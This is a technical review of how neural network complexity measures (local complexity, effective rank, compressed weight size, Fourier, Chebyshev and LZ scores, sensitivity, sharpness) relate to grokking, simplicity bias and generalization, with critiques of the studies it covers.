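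In an experiment with 1,000 MNIST images, local complexity and total variation both dropped late in training as robustness rose. In another, with normally distributed inputs and outputs, local complexity and local rank fell together. Patel and Montúfar found more complicated behaviour in other settings. They don't have a theory of how local complexity changes during training or a bound on test error that uses it.

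### Directions and dimensions of the activations

*Less is More* (2025), a study of language models, examined how the dimension of the activations changes during grokking. It applied the two-neighbour estimator separately to the 64 nearest neighbours of each activation in the last layer and averaged the results. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on between 10% and 50% of the addition table modulo 197, with five random seeds for each share.

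The local dimension rose during the first few thousand steps in every run. In the runs that generalized, it then dropped significantly, just as test accuracy began to rise. The networks trained on 10% and 15% of the table did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and their dimension stayed mostly flat after the initial rise. Training accuracy was almost perfect in all of these runs, but the dimension differed between those that generalized and those that did not, even though the researchers computed it from training data alone. The runs also differed in the amount of data, so the drop within each successful run is better evidence of a link between dimension and generalization than the comparison between runs.

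Truong and colleagues measured how evenly the activations' variance was spread across directions, using its entropy divided by the maximum possible entropy. With 128 dimensions, their values correspond to an effective rank of about 44 at the start and 19 when the network generalized. The entropy declined through most of training and dropped sharply an average of 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%.

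The reported critical threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of generalization. Individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some runs generalized before their entropy fell to 0.609. Entropy also fell in fully connected networks, but they never generalized, so a low effective rank is not sufficient for generalization. The researchers do not claim to have fully shown causation.

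### Compressing the weights

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how small a file can hold a network's weights. Compressing trained weights directly hardly shrinks them, because they still contain random detail from their initial values. The researchers therefore replaced weight matrices with low-rank versions, rounded the numbers and ran an ordinary file compressor, searching for the smallest file that kept the change in loss below a set limit. A 128 × 512 matrix contains 65,536 numbers, but a rank-10 version needs only 10 × (128 + 512) = 6,400.

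One study trained transformers on four arithmetic operations modulo 113. With regularization, the networks' compressed size rose as they memorized and fell as they generalized. Without it, they never generalized and their compressed size tended to stay high. Regularization makes weights easier to compress, so this contrast is limited evidence that compressed size tracks generalization. The rise and fall within each regularized run is better evidence, although regularization also affects compressed size there.

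The result also depends on the compression method. The file compressor alone gave an almost flat curve. Rounding without low-rank versions gave sizes about twice as large and did not show the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction.

Even the smallest files were too large for the description-length bound to guarantee anything about test error. Training on 20% of the table uses 2,553 examples. For that many, the bound is informative only if the whole network fits into about 7,300 bits, but its main weight matrices contain almost 200,000 numbers.

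### The linear mapping number

In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) generalized the count of linear regions to networks with smooth activation functions by defining the linear mapping number. For each pair of inputs, they fit a straight line to each of the network's outputs along the segment between the two inputs. The average r² of these fits, from 0 to 1, is the pair's linear connectivity. The linear mapping number is the effective rank of the matrix of these connectivities.

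If the inputs form three equally large groups, with perfect connectivity inside each group and none between them, the number is exactly 3. For two inputs with connectivity 0.6, the singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the number is 1.65. Multiplying all outputs by a constant doesn't change the number, which avoids a weakness of the Jacobian norm. But r² doesn't depend on the size of a bend, so a tiny ripple in an otherwise constant output counts as much as a large one.

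In a three-layer network trained on addition modulo 31, the number fell steadily between memorization, at about step 200, and generalization, at about step 7,600. It was almost linearly related to the test loss, whereas the size of the weights had a more complicated relation to the loss. The researchers measured from the first hidden layer to the output because the numbers for the embeddings and the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorization.

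On a task that compares two five-bit strings bit by bit with XOR, the measured complexity rose from 15 to 20 after the network had generalized, then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between treating 01 and 10 as one case and treating them as two, which gives three or four cases for each of the five positions, and so 15 or 20 in total. If so, two functions that both solve the task can have clearly different measured complexity.

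de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, use the linear mapping number and local complexity to argue that learning consists of fast curve fitting followed by slow compression. Their own experiments measure something else, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer, which is the amount that the layer's activations reveal about the input. On division modulo 96, training error vanished at about 5,000 steps. Around the same time, test accuracy began to improve and the mutual information began to fall. Both changes ended at about 100,000 steps.

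They also claim that the complexity summed over the whole input space falls. The experiments on local complexity don't establish this, because boundaries that move away from the data may gather elsewhere rather than disappear. Mutual information also has problems as a substitute, because, as Liu and colleagues note, earlier claims that networks reduce it during training proved sensitive to technical details.

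### Which measures move first

| Measure | When it falls | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Local complexity near the data | Before the late gain | None in most runs, 0.01 on MNIST |
| Effective rank of activations | Gradually, then sharply about 1,000 steps before 99% test accuracy | 1 |
| Linear mapping number | From memorization onwards, together with the test loss | 0.2 |
| Local dimension | As test accuracy starts to rise | 0.01 |
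| Mutual information with the input | As test accuracy starts to rise | None |
| Compressed size of the weights | After memorization, as the network generalizes | 1 |

Test loss can fall long before test accuracy rises, because accuracy changes only when the correct answer overtakes all the others. A complexity measure that changes a thousand steps before accuracy may therefore simply be moving with the loss, as the linear mapping number does. How far a measure leads accuracy also depends on what counts as a drop in the measure and on the accuracy at which a network counts as having generalized.

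Weight decay is not necessary for grokking. De Mello Koch and Ghosh used none, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes late generalization on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, while the sum of the squared weights kept growing. Local complexity also fell without weight decay. When Humayun and colleagues varied weight decay, it sometimes hastened the fall and sometimes delayed it. The compressed size may depend on regularization, because the networks trained without it did not grok and so provide no evidence of whether the size would have fallen if they had.

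### What happens when researchers intervene

To test whether a fall in complexity causes generalization, Truong and colleagues kept the entropy of the activations high during training by mixing 10% of another example's activations into each example's own. This delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps, though all ten networks still generalized. The delay was about 8,300 steps when they also made the size of the weights follow its normal course. These results support a causal role for the entropy, but mixing in unrelated activations also makes the task harder, which could itself slow learning.

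The size of the weights also affects how soon a network generalizes. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) measured the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) at which networks normally generalize, then trained networks with the norm held at various multiples of that value. The networks generalized at every norm in the experiment's main range, but each increase of 10% of the normal value roughly doubled the time they needed. Small weights therefore speed up grokking in these networks but are not required for it. The effect changes in networks with layer normalization, because the size of the weights no longer sets the scale of the function.

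Researchers can also penalize complexity directly. DeMoss and colleagues penalized the entropy of the weight matrices' singular values, and their networks grokked, ending with the lowest effective rank and the smallest files. Since they combined this penalty with weight decay and random noise on the weights, the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison. On addition modulo 97, networks grokked with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights or on the singular values of the weight matrices, as they did with a penalty on squared weights. Under the absolute-value penalty, they grokked even though the sum of squared weights grew. Weaker penalties lengthened the delay before the networks generalized.

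The choice among the three penalties matters on some tasks. Suppose a linear model has one training example, which requires that w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, and the true weights are (0, 1). These have the smallest sum of absolute values of all solutions, 1, so a weak penalty on that sum leads to them. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), where the sum is 0.8 compared with 1 for the true weights, so a penalty on squares leads away from the true weights. Notsawo and colleagues found that in larger problems of this kind, weight decay could cause a sudden change in test error, as in grokking, without the network ever reaching the correct solution. Penalizing a complexity measure can therefore produce late generalization, but only if that measure is low for the target.

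*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) tests an extra training loss that arranges the activations according to the true structure of the task. The fastest run generalized 2.75 times sooner than the same network without this loss, although many other runs stalled. When the loss used a shuffled structure instead, none of 20 networks generalized in the time allowed. The true structure also made the weights larger, but none of 15 networks generalized with this weight growth alone.

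## Three measures applied to the same random networks

Most of the experiments above use one measure on one kind of network, so they can't show whether two measures would give consistent results for the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared five measures on truth tables. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for continuous functions. It scores the outputs of networks with random weights by their frequencies, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and by how well they compress.

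### Turning a network into a picture

Each network takes two inputs between −1 and 1 and returns one number. The researchers drew the weights from the uniform distribution commonly used for initialization, multiplied them by an adjustable factor, and computed the output on an evenly spaced 64 × 64 grid of inputs. The 4,096 values form a greyscale image of the function.

The Fourier score is an average frequency. A discrete Fourier transform writes the picture as a sum of waves, each with k₁ cycles across and k₂ cycles down, up to 32 in each direction. If |f̂(k)| is the size of a wave, then

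Fourier complexity = Σ |f̂(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |f̂(k)|

where ‖k‖ = √(k₁² + k₂²). A wave with 3 cycles across and 4 down therefore has frequency 5. If a picture consists of this wave with size 1 and a wave of frequency 1 with size 3, its score is (1·5 + 3·1)/4 = 2.

The polynomial score replaces the waves with Chebyshev polynomials. For one input, these are T₀ = 1, T₁ = x, T₂ = 2x² − 1, T₃ = 4x³ − 3x and so on. For two inputs, each term is a product of one polynomial in each input, with orders n₁ and n₂ and a coefficient c:

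Polynomial complexity = Σ |c(n₁, n₂)| · √(n₁² + n₂²) / Σ |c(n₁, n₂)|

This score can differ from a polynomial's ordinary degree. With one input, x³ equals ¾T₁ + ¼T₃ and scores 1.5. The function x² equals ½T₀ + ½T₂, so it scores 1, the same as x. Subtracting ½ from x² removes the constant term and doubles the score without changing the curve's shape.

For the LZ score, the outputs have to become a sequence of symbols. The researchers rounded each output to one of ten evenly spaced levels between the function's lowest and highest values. If the outputs run from 0 to 9, for example, then 0.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 8.8 become 0, 4, 4 and 9. They read the picture column by column, compressed the sequence with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, and took the size of the resulting dictionary as the score:

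LZ complexity = number of entries in the dictionary

Reading the picture in a snake, zigzag or spiral made very little difference, and neither did using many more levels.

Multiplying a function by a positive constant changes none of the three scores, so they avoid a weakness of the Jacobian norm. The scores have no common unit, so Teney and colleagues rescaled each one to make its observed values run from 0 to 1.

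### What makes a random network complex

All the scores were low for nearly every random ReLU network, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units became much more complex as the weights or the number of layers grew. Weight size matters less in ReLU networks because multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and bias by ten only scales its output. The same change makes a tanh unit ten times steeper around its threshold, so its output can change over a much shorter distance.

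Other parts of the architecture also mattered:

| Change to the network | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|
| More units per layer, or larger biases | None |
| Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU and Swish | Low, with a slight rise for larger weights and more layers |
| Layer normalization | Removes the effect of weight size for every activation function |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Among the lowest scores for every activation function, at any depth |
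| Multiplicative gating, which multiplies two sets of activations | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |

The contrast between ReLU and tanh matches the seven-bit experiments, in which larger initial weights weakened the simplicity bias of tanh networks. *Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* (2024) also found this contrast, in theory and simulations, for inputs on the surface of a sphere. As depth grew, the output of random ReLU networks concentrated on the lowest frequencies, while that of tanh networks moved to higher ones. At 80 layers, four coefficients described a random ReLU network very closely. These coefficients give a constant plus a multiple of each of the three coordinates, so very deep plain ReLU networks can become almost linear.

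Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, to show that a preference for simple functions is not inevitable. It has one layer of sine units with fixed input weights, so each unit produces one wave, and training adjusts only the size and position of the waves. With random weights, all frequencies are equally strong and the picture looks like white noise. The average frequency is high, about 25 on a scale that ends at 45, because there are many more fast waves than slow ones.

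This network also failed to generalize in one experiment, where researchers trained networks to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels. The input was a pixel's position and the output was its grey level. The network without a frequency preference got every training pixel right, but its output on the other pixels looked essentially random.

### From random to trained networks

The central claim of *Neural Redshift* is that an architecture is biased toward functions of a particular complexity, and that this bias is visible with random weights and carries over to training. On this view, a network generalizes well only if the target function has similar complexity.

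The first test used sums of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label is 1 if the remainder when the sum is divided by M is at most M/2, and 0 otherwise. For example, a sum of 15 has label 1 when M = 10 (remainder 5) but label 0 when M = 4 (remainder 3). The labels repeat every M steps as the sum increases, so their frequency rises across the three versions, which used M = 10, 7 and 4.

ReLU networks solved only the version with M = 10. They could fit the training data for the other two but did not generalize. The researchers then multiplied the input of every tanh, Gaussian or sine unit by a constant, the prefactor. This affects the function in the same way as larger weights, without changing the weights. With a well-chosen prefactor, some of these networks learned all three versions. For Gaussian units, the best prefactor increased with the frequency of the target, as the claim predicts.

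In the second test, a network had to predict the value of a handwritten digit on a scale from 0 to 1. A strip next to each digit had a brightness that matched the value in 97% of the training images and was random in the rest. Networks with a small prefactor, which had low LZ complexity before training, relied on the strip. Networks with an intermediate prefactor were best at reading the digits, and those with larger prefactors were worse.

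The reported accuracies in this test look better than they are. The paper defines accuracy as 1 minus the average absolute error and treats 0.5 as chance level, but if all ten digits are equally common, a network that always outputs 0.5 reaches 0.72. How accuracy rises and falls with the prefactor is therefore more informative than its absolute level.

Teney and colleagues argue that the architecture shapes the complexity of both the starting point and the solution, rather than a complex starting point causing a complex solution. In preliminary experiments, they trained ReLU networks on fast waves and then on slower ones. Traces of the fast waves remained at first but disappeared with enough further training. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also made ReLU networks simple again, so their complexity depended on the exact arrangement of the weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian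 or sine units kept some of their complexity after shuffling, which suggests that part of it depends on the sizes of the weights.

### Sequences from untrained language models

Untrained transformers also tend to produce simple output. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) generated binary sequences with untrained GPT-2 language models. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Among a million ten-symbol sequences, each generated by a newly initialized model, simple sequences were far more common than complex ones.

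The preference was very weak in longer sequences. The table shows the average complexity of 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source.

| Source | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The gap between coin flips and the untrained models is statistically beyond doubt, but it is only 0.36 points. Training the Base model lowered complexity by about a hundred times that amount. The measure is also crude. It detects only exact repetition, so a sequence of 99 zeros followed by a one gets the maximum score of 100.

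Goldblum and colleagues also tested trained GPT-3 models on number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) · i. The probability the models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger models assigned more probability to simple sequences than much smaller ones did.

Teney and colleagues varied the architecture of untrained GPT-2 models. They started each sequence with one random token, always chose the most likely next token until they had 100, and averaged the LZ complexity of 1,000 sequences. Replacing the standard GELU units with ReLU lowered complexity, while tanh and sine units raised it. Larger activations also mostly raised it, although some curves had bumps that the researchers could not explain.

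These results resemble those for small networks, but they concern the sequences a model generates, not its whole function from context to next token. The repetition may also have a more specific cause. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to represent input tokens and to rank candidates for the next one, and residual connections carry the current token's entry through to the output. This could make an untrained model repeat its last token, but it can't be the whole explanation, because changing the activation function also changed the scores.

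### Why the three measures agree

The three scores correlated closely across the random networks, and their maps of complexity against depth and weight size looked nearly identical. This is good evidence that the contrast between ReLU and tanh networks doesn't depend on one particular formula, but weaker evidence that the measures agree in general.

The Fourier and Chebyshev measures are almost the same. Chebyshev polynomials satisfy T_k(cos θ) = cos(kθ), so a Chebyshev expansion is a sum of cosine waves on a stretched axis. Teney and colleagues call it a minor variation of Fourier analysis. LZ complexity works differently, but it also gives a low score to any smooth picture, because neighbouring points mostly fall on the same level and form long runs. The sample also ranged from smooth gradients to noise, which almost any sensible measure would separate.

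The comparison covers only functions of two inputs. A grid with 64 points per side would need about 10¹⁸ points for ten inputs, and a small photograph has thousands of inputs. For the digits, the researchers therefore computed only the LZ complexity of the changes in output along straight lines between random corners of the input space. Most of those lines pass through images that look nothing like digits.

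Different functions can also have the same score. A plain wave of frequency 2 has the same Fourier score as the mixture of frequencies 1 and 5 above. Teney and colleagues checked that the spectra of their random networks always had a single peak, so such mixtures did not distort this comparison, but trained networks may have less regular spectra. The pictures from different activation functions also had distinctive patterns that the scores did not measure. These differences could matter for learning, since some activation functions failed on the sums whatever the prefactor, even though matching the complexity of the target helped.

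### Tasks that favour complex functions

In 2025, Teney and colleagues learned activation functions with an algorithm that describes each function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a new network with this function, and an outer loop adjusts the points to improve the network's performance on held-out data. The algorithm does not use a complexity score.

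ReLU was already close to the best choice for image classification, but not when the networks had to predict the class as a number, which the researchers rounded to the nearest class.

| Data | Accuracy with ReLU | With an activation function learned on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

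On this task, more accurate networks also computed more complex functions, but accuracy and complexity were not correlated in classification. This may be partly because the classes of clothing and photographs are numbered arbitrarily. If cats are numbered 3 and deer 4, a network has to output neighbouring values for unrelated pictures, which requires an irregular function.

On 16 tabular data sets, such as electricity prices, the complexity level that gave the best accuracy varied by data set. ReLU networks did fairly well where a low level was best. Elsewhere, learned activation functions gave larger gains and closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees, whose output jumps abruptly when one input crosses a threshold. On addition modulo 27, networks with learned activation functions that resembled sine waves generalized about ten times sooner than ReLU networks, practically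 eliminating grokking.

These gains don't prove that higher complexity caused them. A learned activation function can suit a task in many ways. For example, a sine wave suits modular addition because both repeat. On SVHN, networks with ReLU and networks with learned functions reached different accuracies at the same complexity. The learned functions also didn't always transfer to other datasets. The one learned on SVHN lowered accuracy on MNIST from 76.7% to 61.0%.

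The 2025 experiments measured complexity by total variation along lines between training examples. For each line, the researchers first subtracted the straight path between the outputs at its two ends, so a linear function scores zero. This score correlated closely with a Fourier score on one of the tabular data sets. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, which found no trend in total variation on CLIP models, used a formula without this subtraction. Its score therefore includes the output's straight rise or fall between two images, which could hide differences in how much the output bends.

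### Effective degree and sharpness

Zhang, Li and colleagues' polynomial measure, effective degree, applies the Chebyshev score along these lines between examples. Using lines avoids the huge number of terms that a polynomial in thousands of inputs would have, and a polynomial rarely loses degree when restricted to a line. For example, x₁x₂ becomes (a + bt)(c + dt), which is quadratic unless b or d is zero. The researchers prove that a random line preserves the degree with probability 1 if the inputs have a continuous distribution.

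The measure has a normalized version and a raw one, Σ |c_k| · k, which is not divided by the total size of the coefficients. To check both versions, the researchers trained networks to reproduce known polynomials almost perfectly, then repeated the test with all target values doubled.

| Degree of target | Raw | Normalized | Raw, doubled outputs | Normalized, doubled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
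| 1 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 2.33 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 2.92 | 1.17 | 5.30 | 1.17 |

Both the raw and normalized scores ranked the three targets correctly. But the raw score roughly doubles when the outputs double, so a quadratic function with large outputs can outrank a degree-5 function with small ones. The normalized score doesn't have this problem, but it depends on constants added to the function. The linear target scores only 0.29 because it includes constants of 1 to 3, which count as degree zero.

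The main comparison was with sharpness, a popular predictor of generalization. Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights move a short distance in the worst direction. Rescaling units can change sharpness without changing the function, which adaptive sharpness is designed to correct. Among the 27 ResNet18 configurations on CIFAR-10, effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy, higher than the correlation for either kind of sharpness. For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, effective degree still rose as the gap grew, while both kinds of sharpness fell.

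The comparison used whichever version of each measure correlated best, which inflates all the correlations. The ResNet18 configurations also differed only in learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The learning rate varied by a factor of 100 and could have caused the changes in both effective degree and the gap.

Effective degree also tracked grokking on division modulo 97. It rose while a transformer memorized the training data, peaked near the drop in validation loss and then fell. The networks were trained without weight decay and their weights kept growing, so smaller weights can't explain the fall. Neither kind of sharpness marked the transition clearly.

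A more direct test is to penalize effective degree during training. This raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%, compared with 87.9% for training methods that reduce sharpness. The penalty used the correct labels in place of the network's own outputs at the ends of each line, but most of the gain remained when it used the network's outputs instead (90.0%). The gain disappeared when the lines ran between images of random pixels (87.3%), so the penalty helps only if it simplifies the function near real images.

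The penalty did not help when the simple feature was the wrong one to learn. Zhang, Li and colleagues joined pictures of the digits 0 and 1 to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half of the image was enough to predict the label. The network relied on the digits with or without the penalty, and its accuracy fell to 48% when the digits were random.

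## Where the measures disagree and how that changes conclusions about simplicity bias

Teney and colleagues applied three measures to random networks, and the measures agreed closely on functions that ranged from smooth gradients to noise. But two reasonable measures can rank other functions in opposite orders, and the choice of measure then determines whether a result supports or contradicts simplicity bias.

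### Five functions of seven bits

Five functions of seven input bits are enough to show that the measures disagree. The first is constant, the second copies the last input bit, and the third is the parity of all seven bits. The fourth outputs 1 on a randomly chosen half of the 128 inputs. The fifth outputs 1 on only five inputs, which are 11, 37, 62, 88 and 115 when read as binary numbers. These five inputs are isolated from each other, since any two differ in at least four bits.

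| Measure | Constant | Copy a bit | Five isolated ones | Random balanced | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ complexity | 7 | 21 | 45.5 | about 150 | 91 |
| Entropy | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Average sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Fourier degree | 0 | 1 | 7 | usually 7 | 7 |
| AND terms in the shortest formula | 0 | 1 | 5 | under 64 | 64 |
| Linear pieces needed (at most) | 1 | 1 | 6 | about 64 | 7 |
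| Input directions needed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table with five ones has an LZ complexity of 45.5. Read forwards, it splits into seven words: a single zero; ten zeros and a one; twelve zeros; thirteen zeros and a one; 24 zeros, a one and 25 zeros; a one and 26 zeros; and a one and the last twelve zeros. Read backwards, it splits into six. The score is the average of the two counts, 6.5, multiplied by log₂(128) = 7. Parity has 13 words in each direction, and a random table typically has about 21.

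The average sensitivity is 70/128 = 0.55. Each of the five isolated 1s has seven neighbours that output 0, which makes 35 pairs of neighbours with different outputs, and each pair is counted from both ends. In a random balanced table, a neighbour's output differs with probability 64/127, so the expected average sensitivity is 7 × 64/127 = 3.5.

The squared Frobenius norm of the input Jacobian can equal the sensitivity of a Boolean function. This happens at the corners of the cube if we extend the function to the interior with a polynomial that is linear in each input. The derivative with respect to one bit is then the output with that bit on minus the output with it off, which is 0, 1 or −1, so the squared norm counts the bits that change the output when flipped. But a network that computes the same function could change abruptly between the corners and be flat at all of them, and its Jacobian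 there would be zero whatever the sensitivity.

The coefficient of the seven-bit parity is zero only if the function outputs 1 on as many inputs with an even number of set bits as with an odd number. If the function outputs 1 on five inputs, these counts can't be equal, so the coefficient isn't zero and the Fourier degree is 7.

*Measuring logic complexity can guide pattern discovery in empirical systems* (2016) measures a function's complexity by the number of AND terms in the shortest formula that joins such terms with OR. Parity has the highest possible count because no two inputs for which it outputs 1 differ in just one bit, so each needs its own term. A random function outputs 1 on many pairs of inputs that differ in one bit, and each such pair can share a term. The same paper finds that threshold functions, the kind a single unit computes, are more complex than typical functions. For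 instance, seven-bit majority needs 35 terms, one for each group of four bits.

*Linear pieces and directions.* A ReLU network can compute parity from the number of set bits alone, using a zigzag of seven linear pieces. For the function with five isolated ones, it can use one unit for each of those inputs, with each unit cutting off a single corner of the cube. The random function takes about 64 pieces if the network reads the bits as a binary number and fits the output as a piecewise linear function of that number. These counts are upper limits, since smaller constructions may exist.

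Parity can be computed from one direction in the input space, so the first layer's weights can have rank 1. By this measure, parity is as simple as copying a bit, and so is every other non-constant function in the table. Reading the input bits as a binary number gives a weighted sum, with weights 64, 32 and so on down to 1. This sum is different for every input, so a network can compute any of these functions from it. The lowest possible rank therefore can't distinguish between non-constant Boolean functions, although the rank that a trained network actually uses might.

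The measures agree that the constant function is simplest, but they agree on little else. Parity has a much lower LZ complexity than a random table but twice the sensitivity. The measures also disagree about whether copying a bit is simpler than picking out five isolated inputs. *Sometimes less is more* suggests that the competing definitions of simplicity probably correlate strongly outside carefully constructed functions. That may be true of most functions that networks learn, but the measures disagree on parity, which is a standard test case in this field.

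### What it means that networks avoid parity

Bhattamishra and colleagues drew ten million random transformers, and none computed five-bit parity. No function is more sensitive than parity, so its absence is what simplicity bias predicts if simple means insensitive. But parity also has a short description, since a one-line program computes it for any number of bits, and by that measure its absence looks like an exception.

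LZ complexity doesn't settle whether parity is an exception to simplicity bias. The 32-bit table of five-bit parity has nine words and scores 5 × 9 = 45, about as much as a random table of the same length. Five-bit parity therefore isn't simple by this measure, and its absence is consistent with simplicity bias. Parity scores clearly lower than random tables only when the tables are longer. But with seven bits, the estimated upper limit on parity's probability is already 2^(−0.7 × 91), less than one in 10¹⁹, and no feasible sample could show whether parity is even rarer than that.

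The rule that the last two of five bits are equal is a clearer exception, with an LZ score of 20. It never appeared in 100 million draws. If the seven-bit slope of 0.7 holds roughly for five bits, the upper limit on its probability is 2⁻¹⁴, which would allow about 6,000 appearances.

Both measures rank functions differently from what a single threshold unit can compute. The unit can copy a bit, but no choice of weights lets it compute the function with five isolated ones, even though that function has lower average sensitivity. The function outputs 1 on inputs 11 and 37, which differ in four bits. Swapping one of those bits between them gives two inputs on which the function outputs 0. The weighted sums of the new pair add up to the same total as those of the old pair, so if both old sums exceed the threshold, at least one of the new sums must exceed it too.

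This holds even though tables with few ones are common in such units. In the perceptron theorem of Mingard and colleagues, a table with exactly five ones is as likely as one with 64 ones, but all of that probability belongs to other arrangements of the five ones. For LZ, the problem appears with seven-bit majority, which a single unit can compute. Majority has ten words in each direction and scores 70, while the equality of the last two bits, which a single unit cannot compute, scores 28.

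### What an upper bound can predict

The compression argument gives only an upper bound on a function's probability, so a rare simple function doesn't contradict it. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* describes such functions as patterns that the map is bad at generating. It also shows that outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is about 0.2%.

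The reply is correct, but it makes the theory much weaker. The bound implies that complex functions are rare, but we can't use it to work out whether a particular simple function, such as parity, is common or rare.

Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, measured this loss in four systems, none of them a neural network. For each pair of outputs, they predicted that the one with the lower LZ complexity would be more probable, and guessed when the scores were equal. Guessing on every pair would be right half the time.

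| System | Pairs from random inputs | Pairs drawn evenly from all outputs seen |
|---|---|---|
| A simple string-transforming machine | 79% | 63% |
| Economic time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA folding | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

Complexity alone thus predicts quite a lot without any knowledge of the system, but it is wrong about one pair in five even in the easier test. The 63% is the most trustworthy figure in the last column because the other three systems had too many outputs to sample thoroughly, which inflates their results.

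Some of the errors follow a pattern. Among strings with the same LZ score, those that switched more often between 0 and 1 were rarer in three of the four systems. The correlations ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 at the lowest complexity levels and were weaker at higher ones. In the economic data, a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about a thousand times as common as a row of 1s with a single 0 in the middle. Counting switches along a string is somewhat like counting the input bits that change a function's output when flipped, so sensitivity may also capture part of what LZ misses in networks, though on current evidence this is a guess.

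Another way to improve the predictions is to include the complexity of the inputs that produce each output. This narrowed the scatter for RNA and the string machine in *Generic predictions*, but narrowed it less for a perceptron. It also requires going through all the inputs, which for a network are all the possible settings of its weights.

The rule that any simpler function is more likely than any more complex one is too strong. *a brief note on simplicity bias* calls this rule pointwise simplicity bias and points out that, even if it held, random weights would not be guaranteed to produce a simple function.

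### Forty measures on thousands of image classifiers

If the measures disagree, we might prefer the one that best predicts generalization. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, training algorithm, weight decay and width. That makes 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeated runs and a second data set brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same loss, because otherwise the loss would have predicted generalization.

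Each of the 40 measures was scored with Kendall's τ. Every pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher complexity also has the larger generalization gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and τ is the average over all pairs. For example, if three networks have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 10, 15 and 12 percentage points, two pairs agree and one doesn't, so τ = (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

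A measure can get a high τ by tracking a single setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that ranking networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would give a τ of 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results.

| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average τ with one setting varied |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
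| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Depth only (hypothetical) | 0.362 | 0.11 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the norm. Much of its success in predicting generalization came from comparing networks of different depths, where its τ was 0.934. When the learning rate varied instead, its τ was 0.049. The spectral bound, which relies on the product of the layers' spectral norms, did worst. Networks that were more complex by this measure tended to generalize better.

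Sharpness did well. When the researchers ranked the networks by their true generalization gap plus random noise of two percentage points, the ranking scored 0.487 in the controlled comparison, slightly less than sharpness. But sharpness measures how the loss changes when the weights change, which isn't obviously a measure of how simple the learned function is.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to averaging a measure's errors across situations, because the average can hide a consistent failure. A measure that is right in nine situations and always wrong in the tenth has an average error of 10%, but it has failed as a theory of generalization. The researchers tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with about 1.6 million comparisons. Each compared two networks that differed in one setting, such as having two layers instead of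 three, and the researchers repeated it with different random seeds. For every measure, there was at least one such difference where it was wrong every time about which network would generalize better.

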